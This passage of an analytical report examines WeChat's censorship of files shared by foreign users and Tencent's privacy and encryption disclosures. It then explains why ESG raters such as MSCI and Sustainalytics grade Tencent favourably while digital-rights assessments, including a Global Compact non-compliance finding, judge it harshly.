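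The foreign users noticed nothing, because their own files arrived normally. The South China Morning Post reported that WeChat blacklisted files it judged sensitive, and that users registered in China could then neither send nor receive them. Citizen Lab's researchers looked for an explanation in WeChat's policies and asked the company directly, but got no clear account of the practice either way, according to the Munk School, which houses Citizen Lab.

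Inquirer Technology's *WeChat content outside China used for censorship* (2020) reports that Tencent rejected the suggestion that it monitored international users and said that the content they share is private. This reply does not explain the experiment. A company may regard a conversation as private because no employee reads it, even if its software checks every file.

The study covered images and documents, not text messages. Its tests ran from November 2019 to January 2020, as NDTV noted, so WeChat may work differently today. The results do not show that Tencent kept the conversations. In its 2022 report, Tencent said it does not retain users' chat data and that Weixin stores chats on users' devices. That is compatible with the study's findings, since a server can analyse a file as it passes through and keep only the fingerprint. Tencent does not repeat the statement about chat data in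 the privacy sections of its 2023 and 2025 reports.

In October 2024, Citizen Lab published an analysis of the encryption between the WeChat app and Tencent's servers. The researchers found weaknesses in Tencent's modified version of a standard protocol but could not develop an attack that defeated the encryption completely. WeChat also lacks end-to-end encryption, which would prevent Tencent from reading messages. In the 2025 report, Tencent lists encryption among its safeguards for personal information but does not tell users that their messages are readable on its servers.

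## How have ESG raters and investors judged the disclosures?

Tencent's grades from commercial rating agencies have improved since 2023, but organisations that assess human rights and digital rights have judged it much less favourably. One agency, Sustainalytics, has called Tencent a low-risk company while listing it as a violator of human rights principles.

### The grades

The index provider MSCI raised Tencent's ESG rating from BB to BBB in 2024 and, as Tencent notes in its 2025 report, to A in October 2025. S&P Global gave the company 61 out of 100 in November 2025. Federated Hermes' *Tencent case study* (2023) reported in December 2023 that Sustainalytics, owned by Morningstar, had moved Tencent from "medium risk" to "low risk".

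MSCI grades companies on a seven-step scale from AAA down to CCC. It classes only AAA and AA companies as "leaders", and counts A, BBB and BB as average (Wang, Shibano and colleagues, 2025, *APAC ESG Ratings Leaders and Upgrades in 2024*). Tencent's rise from BB to A has therefore taken it from the bottom of the average group to the top.

Tencent's A from October 2025 comes from an older version of MSCI's rating model. MSCI scheduled a re-rating of every company under a new version for March 2026. In simulations, about 63% of companies kept their grade (MSCI, 2026).

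### How MSCI arrives at a grade

MSCI has a list of 33 "key issues", such as carbon emissions, human capital development, and privacy and data security. It selects those that could affect profits in a company's industry, scores the company from 0 to 10 on each and calculates a weighted average. It then adjusts this average against the company's industry peers to get a final score from 0 to 10. This range is divided into seven equal bands, each with a letter rating. BBB runs from about 4.3 to 5.7, and A from about 5.7 to 7.1.

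The example below is simplified, and all its numbers are invented:

| Key issue | Weight | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 40% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Privacy and data security | 25% | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Human capital | 20% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Carbon emissions | 15% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| **Weighted average** | | 5.05 | 5.55 |
| **Score against peers** | | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| **Grade** | | BBB | A |

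Suppose the weighted averages in this industry run from 3 to 7. The score against peers is the company's position in that range, on a scale of 0 to 10. Before the change it is (5.05 − 3) ÷ (7 − 3) × 10, or about 5.1, and afterwards it is (5.55 − 3) ÷ (7 − 3) × 10, or about 6.4. Two extra points on privacy raise the average by only half a point, but they raise the score against peers by 1.25 points, enough for a higher grade.

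The company would have stayed at BBB if all its peers had also gained half a point. It would have reached the same A with no change in privacy if it had gained 1.25 points on governance instead, so readers can't tell from a new letter rating which issue's score changed.

MSCI's 2026 presentation explains its privacy scoring with the example of an unnamed American electronics company. MSCI looks at ten indicators, including the scope of the data protection policy, the frequency of security audits, staff training and certificates. The company earns 9.0 for these practices and loses 1.3 for controversies. MSCI takes the information on practices from public disclosures, so a company can raise its score by publishing more about its policies. Tencent's reports contain a good deal of such material. None of the ten indicators covers AI or the number of government requests for user data.

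MSCI (2025) also announced that the new model would give less weight to controversies that are over or that involve a company only indirectly.

There is no good evidence that Tencent's AI disclosures led to either upgrade. Tencent announced the 2025 upgrade in its executive summary without giving a reason. That upgrade also came six months before the report that presented Tencent's Responsible AI Principles and ISO 42001 certificate, although MSCI could have seen some of this elsewhere. In 2024, 26% of the Chinese companies in MSCI's index were upgraded and 8% were downgraded, which Wang and colleagues link to new official disclosure rules. They attribute the upgrades of technology companies in the region partly to better corporate governance and business ethics. They mention AI as a reason for these companies to compete for talent, but don't credit the companies with governing it well.

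### Sustainalytics and unmanaged risk

Sustainalytics estimates how exposed a company is to ESG risks that could cost it money, subtracts the risk that the company manages, and reports the remainder as its score. A score of 10 to 20 is low risk, 20 to 30 is medium and 30 to 40 is high. Sustainalytics uses the same scale for all industries and does not adjust scores to a company's industry peers.

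In May 2025, Sustainalytics' *Tencent Holdings Ltd* page listed an ESG risk score of 18.8 for the company, which ranked it 285th of 961 software and services companies. Lower scores are better. Sustainalytics rated Tencent's exposure to ESG risks as medium and its management of them as strong. Alphabet, Google's parent company, scored 24.9, and Meta scored 32.7, close to the bottom of the industry.

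Federated Hermes reports Sustainalytics' reasons for the earlier upgrade to low risk, which all concern privacy rather than AI. Tencent had set up a taskforce on personal information and regularly carried out privacy impact assessments. It also collected user data only for stated purposes and told users about data breaches and major policy changes.

They also describe procedures, which Tencent can change, as its looser wording on privacy impact assessments in the 2025 report suggests.

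### What one investor group asked for

EOS, the part of Federated Hermes that represents investors in talks with companies, has pressed Tencent on AI and privacy since January 2019. Its case study is unusually useful because it includes requests that Tencent did not meet:

| What EOS asked for | What Tencent had done by December 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cover AI ethics in the next ESG report (January 2019) | Described its approach to AI in its yearly reports, with a separate section by the 2021 edition |
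| Adopt principles for the ethical use of AI (2019) | Published four principles, which it dates to 2018 |
| Explain privacy by design in more detail (2020) | Began to describe privacy assessments before product launches |
| Publish regular transparency reports on requests for user data (2020) | Did not publish any, but issued a WeChat policy on government requests |
| Disclose the range of purposes for which it uses algorithms (2022) | Gave many examples, but considered a full list too burdensome |
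| Make privacy policies easier to read (2023) | EOS was still asking |

In 2020, EOS also raised reports that WeChat accounts registered abroad were under surveillance, and asked for more clarity about countries whose laws differ from China's. Tencent said it was ready to comply with the PIPL, a reply that did not address the question about users outside China.

It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from EOS. Federated Hermes's list of "engagement outcomes" includes a central website for privacy policies and a way to opt out of personalised advertising on WeChat, both from 2018. EOS first raised these issues with Tencent in January 2019, so it can't have caused either. The PIPL is at least as good an explanation for some of the later changes, since Tencent had to comply with it whatever its investors wanted. EOS may still have influenced what Tencent explained in its reports, but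 timing alone does not prove it.

Tencent checked the case study for accuracy before publication, which makes factual errors less likely but means the study is not a fully independent assessment. Federated Hermes also has an interest, because it publishes such studies to demonstrate its work.

### The Global Compact allegation

In May 2023, EOS raised with Tencent an allegation by Sustainalytics that the company was in breach of Principle 2 of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary UN initiative on responsible business. Principle 2 says companies should make sure they are not complicit in human rights abuses. The allegation concerned content moderation and the sharing of user data with the Chinese government.

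In late August 2022, Sustainalytics moved Tencent from its watchlist to "non-compliant", along with the search company Baidu and the social network Weibo. It told Reuters that censorship in China was increasing and that the three companies played a significant role in it (Malay Mail, 2022). It also said the allegations had grown to affect more groups of people. Sustainalytics is a private research firm, and its judgement is not a ruling by the UN or a court.

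The downgrade led the American asset manager WisdomTree to remove the three companies from two of its indices. According to China Economic Review's *Tencent rated as ‘non-compliant’ on ESG issues*, more than 40 European ESG funds also sold Tencent shares worth $1.2 billion. Some of these sales may not have been about human rights, since investors were also worried about the Chinese government's crackdown on technology companies.

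New European rules later gave such lists more weight. Since 21 May 2025, existing EU funds with "ESG" or similar terms in their names have had to exclude companies that violate the Global Compact's principles. Morningstar's *Your ESG Fund May Have to Sell These Stocks* (2024) named Tencent as one of the holdings most affected. But of the 2,320 funds examined in Morningstar Sustainalytics' *ESMA Guidelines on ESG Funds' Names* (2025), 153 held Tencent in May 2024 and 152 held it in March 2025. Over the same period, the number holding the oil company TotalEnergies fell from 280 to 214.

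Sustainalytics still considered Tencent non-compliant at that time, citing widespread censorship and surveillance without adequate safeguards for free expression and privacy. It explains the stable holdings by saying that other data providers and fund managers probably judge the company differently. Under the same European rule, one fund may have to sell Tencent while another can keep it, depending on whose research they use.

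The case was still open on 31 March 2026. Morningstar Sustainalytics' *Engagement 360 2026 Q1 Report* (2026) lists it under "Involvement With Entities Violating Human Rights" and dates it to 2021. It rates both Tencent's progress and response "Poor", the second-lowest of five ratings. "Poor" progress means a company has shown willingness but taken no measures, and a "Poor" response means it replied at first but did not properly address the issues and is unwilling to engage further. Sustainalytics runs these talks with companies that are on its watchlist or non-compliant, so Tencent was presumably still in one of those groups.

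Morningstar Sustainalytics can abandon an engagement case after two years of poor results. Its *Global Standards Engagement 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists three Chinese companies whose cases it abandoned for this reason in 2025, and 12 cases that it resolved. Tencent is in neither group.

Tencent declined to comment to Reuters in 2022. In its feedback on the EOS case study, it said it strives to obey the law in every country where it operates. That statement does not rebut the allegation, because Chinese law requires much of the censorship that Sustainalytics objects to. Tencent joined the UN Global Compact on 30 August 2023, a year after the downgrade, according to the Compact's *Company Information* page. Members commit to the Compact's principles and report on their progress, but joining does not show that a company complies with them.

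### The digital-rights ranking

Ranking Digital Rights scores companies on what they publish about governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Its *Tencent Holdings Limited* (2019) placed the company tenth of 12. Tencent had improved its explanation of how it handles user data, but it disclosed almost nothing about how it oversees its effect on human rights. The researchers made allowance for Chinese law, which prevents companies from publishing details of government demands, but they found no legal obstacle to better policies on handling and securing user data, or to stating how long Tencent keeps it.

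Tencent tied with Amazon for last place in Ranking Digital Rights' 2022 ranking. The organization's *Tencent Holdings Limited* page gives the company an overall score of 25%, nearly three points higher than in 2020. Tencent received 36% for privacy, 15% for freedom of expression and 13% for governance.

The changes on privacy were mixed. Tencent had set up a team to protect personal information, trained its staff, opened a channel for complaints and commissioned outside security audits. It also said for the first time that it assessed privacy risks before launching products. But it had stopped explaining how it infers information about users, and its new company-wide privacy policy revealed less than the old one. Chinese regulators had also found that Tencent's apps collected too much data, and in November 2021 they ordered the company to submit the apps to a privacy inspection before updating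 them.

The ranking has no separate category for algorithms, but Ranking Digital Rights found Tencent's information on how it develops and uses them incomplete, and saw no evidence that Tencent assessed their risks. It counted only policies in force on 1 November 2021, so this criticism does not apply to the controls Tencent described in its 2023 to 2025 reports. The cut-off may also explain why Ranking Digital Rights found nothing on how Tencent handles government requests, while EOS later credited the company with a WeChat policy on such requests.

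Tencent did not respond to an invitation to comment on its 2022 Ranking Digital Rights result, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tencent did not respond to Ranking Digital Rights Scorecard 2022*. A broader and harsher assessment, World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tencent* (2023), gave the company 2.5 points out of 20, including 1 out of 10 for respecting human rights.

### Why the judgements differ

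ESG raters often disagree. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies, including MSCI, Sustainalytics and S&P Global, in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The average correlation between their ratings was 0.54, where 1 would mean that two agencies' ratings move perfectly in step. The researchers traced 56% of the divergence to measurement, where agencies assess the same topic with different indicators. Another 38% came from scope, or which topics an agency includes, and only 6% from the weight it gives them. They also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company tends to influence its scores on individual topics.

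The paper did not study Ranking Digital Rights, but its categories of scope, weight and measurement help to explain Tencent's results. Ranking Digital Rights has a narrower scope than MSCI and looks much more closely at censorship, government demands and users' control over their data. Privacy is one issue among several in an MSCI grade, so good scores on staff or governance can make up for a weak privacy score. The two also measure policies differently. MSCI can give points for a published data protection policy, while Ranking Digital Rights examines what the policy tells users and marks the company down if it is vague.

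The raters also have different ideas of risk. MSCI's grade and Sustainalytics' risk score cover issues that could affect a company's finances. Refusing to censor WeChat would probably threaten Tencent's business in China far more than complying. But Sustainalytics also screens companies for complicity in human rights abuses, and in that screen the same compliance counts against Tencent. This is how the agency can reach both of its conclusions about the company.
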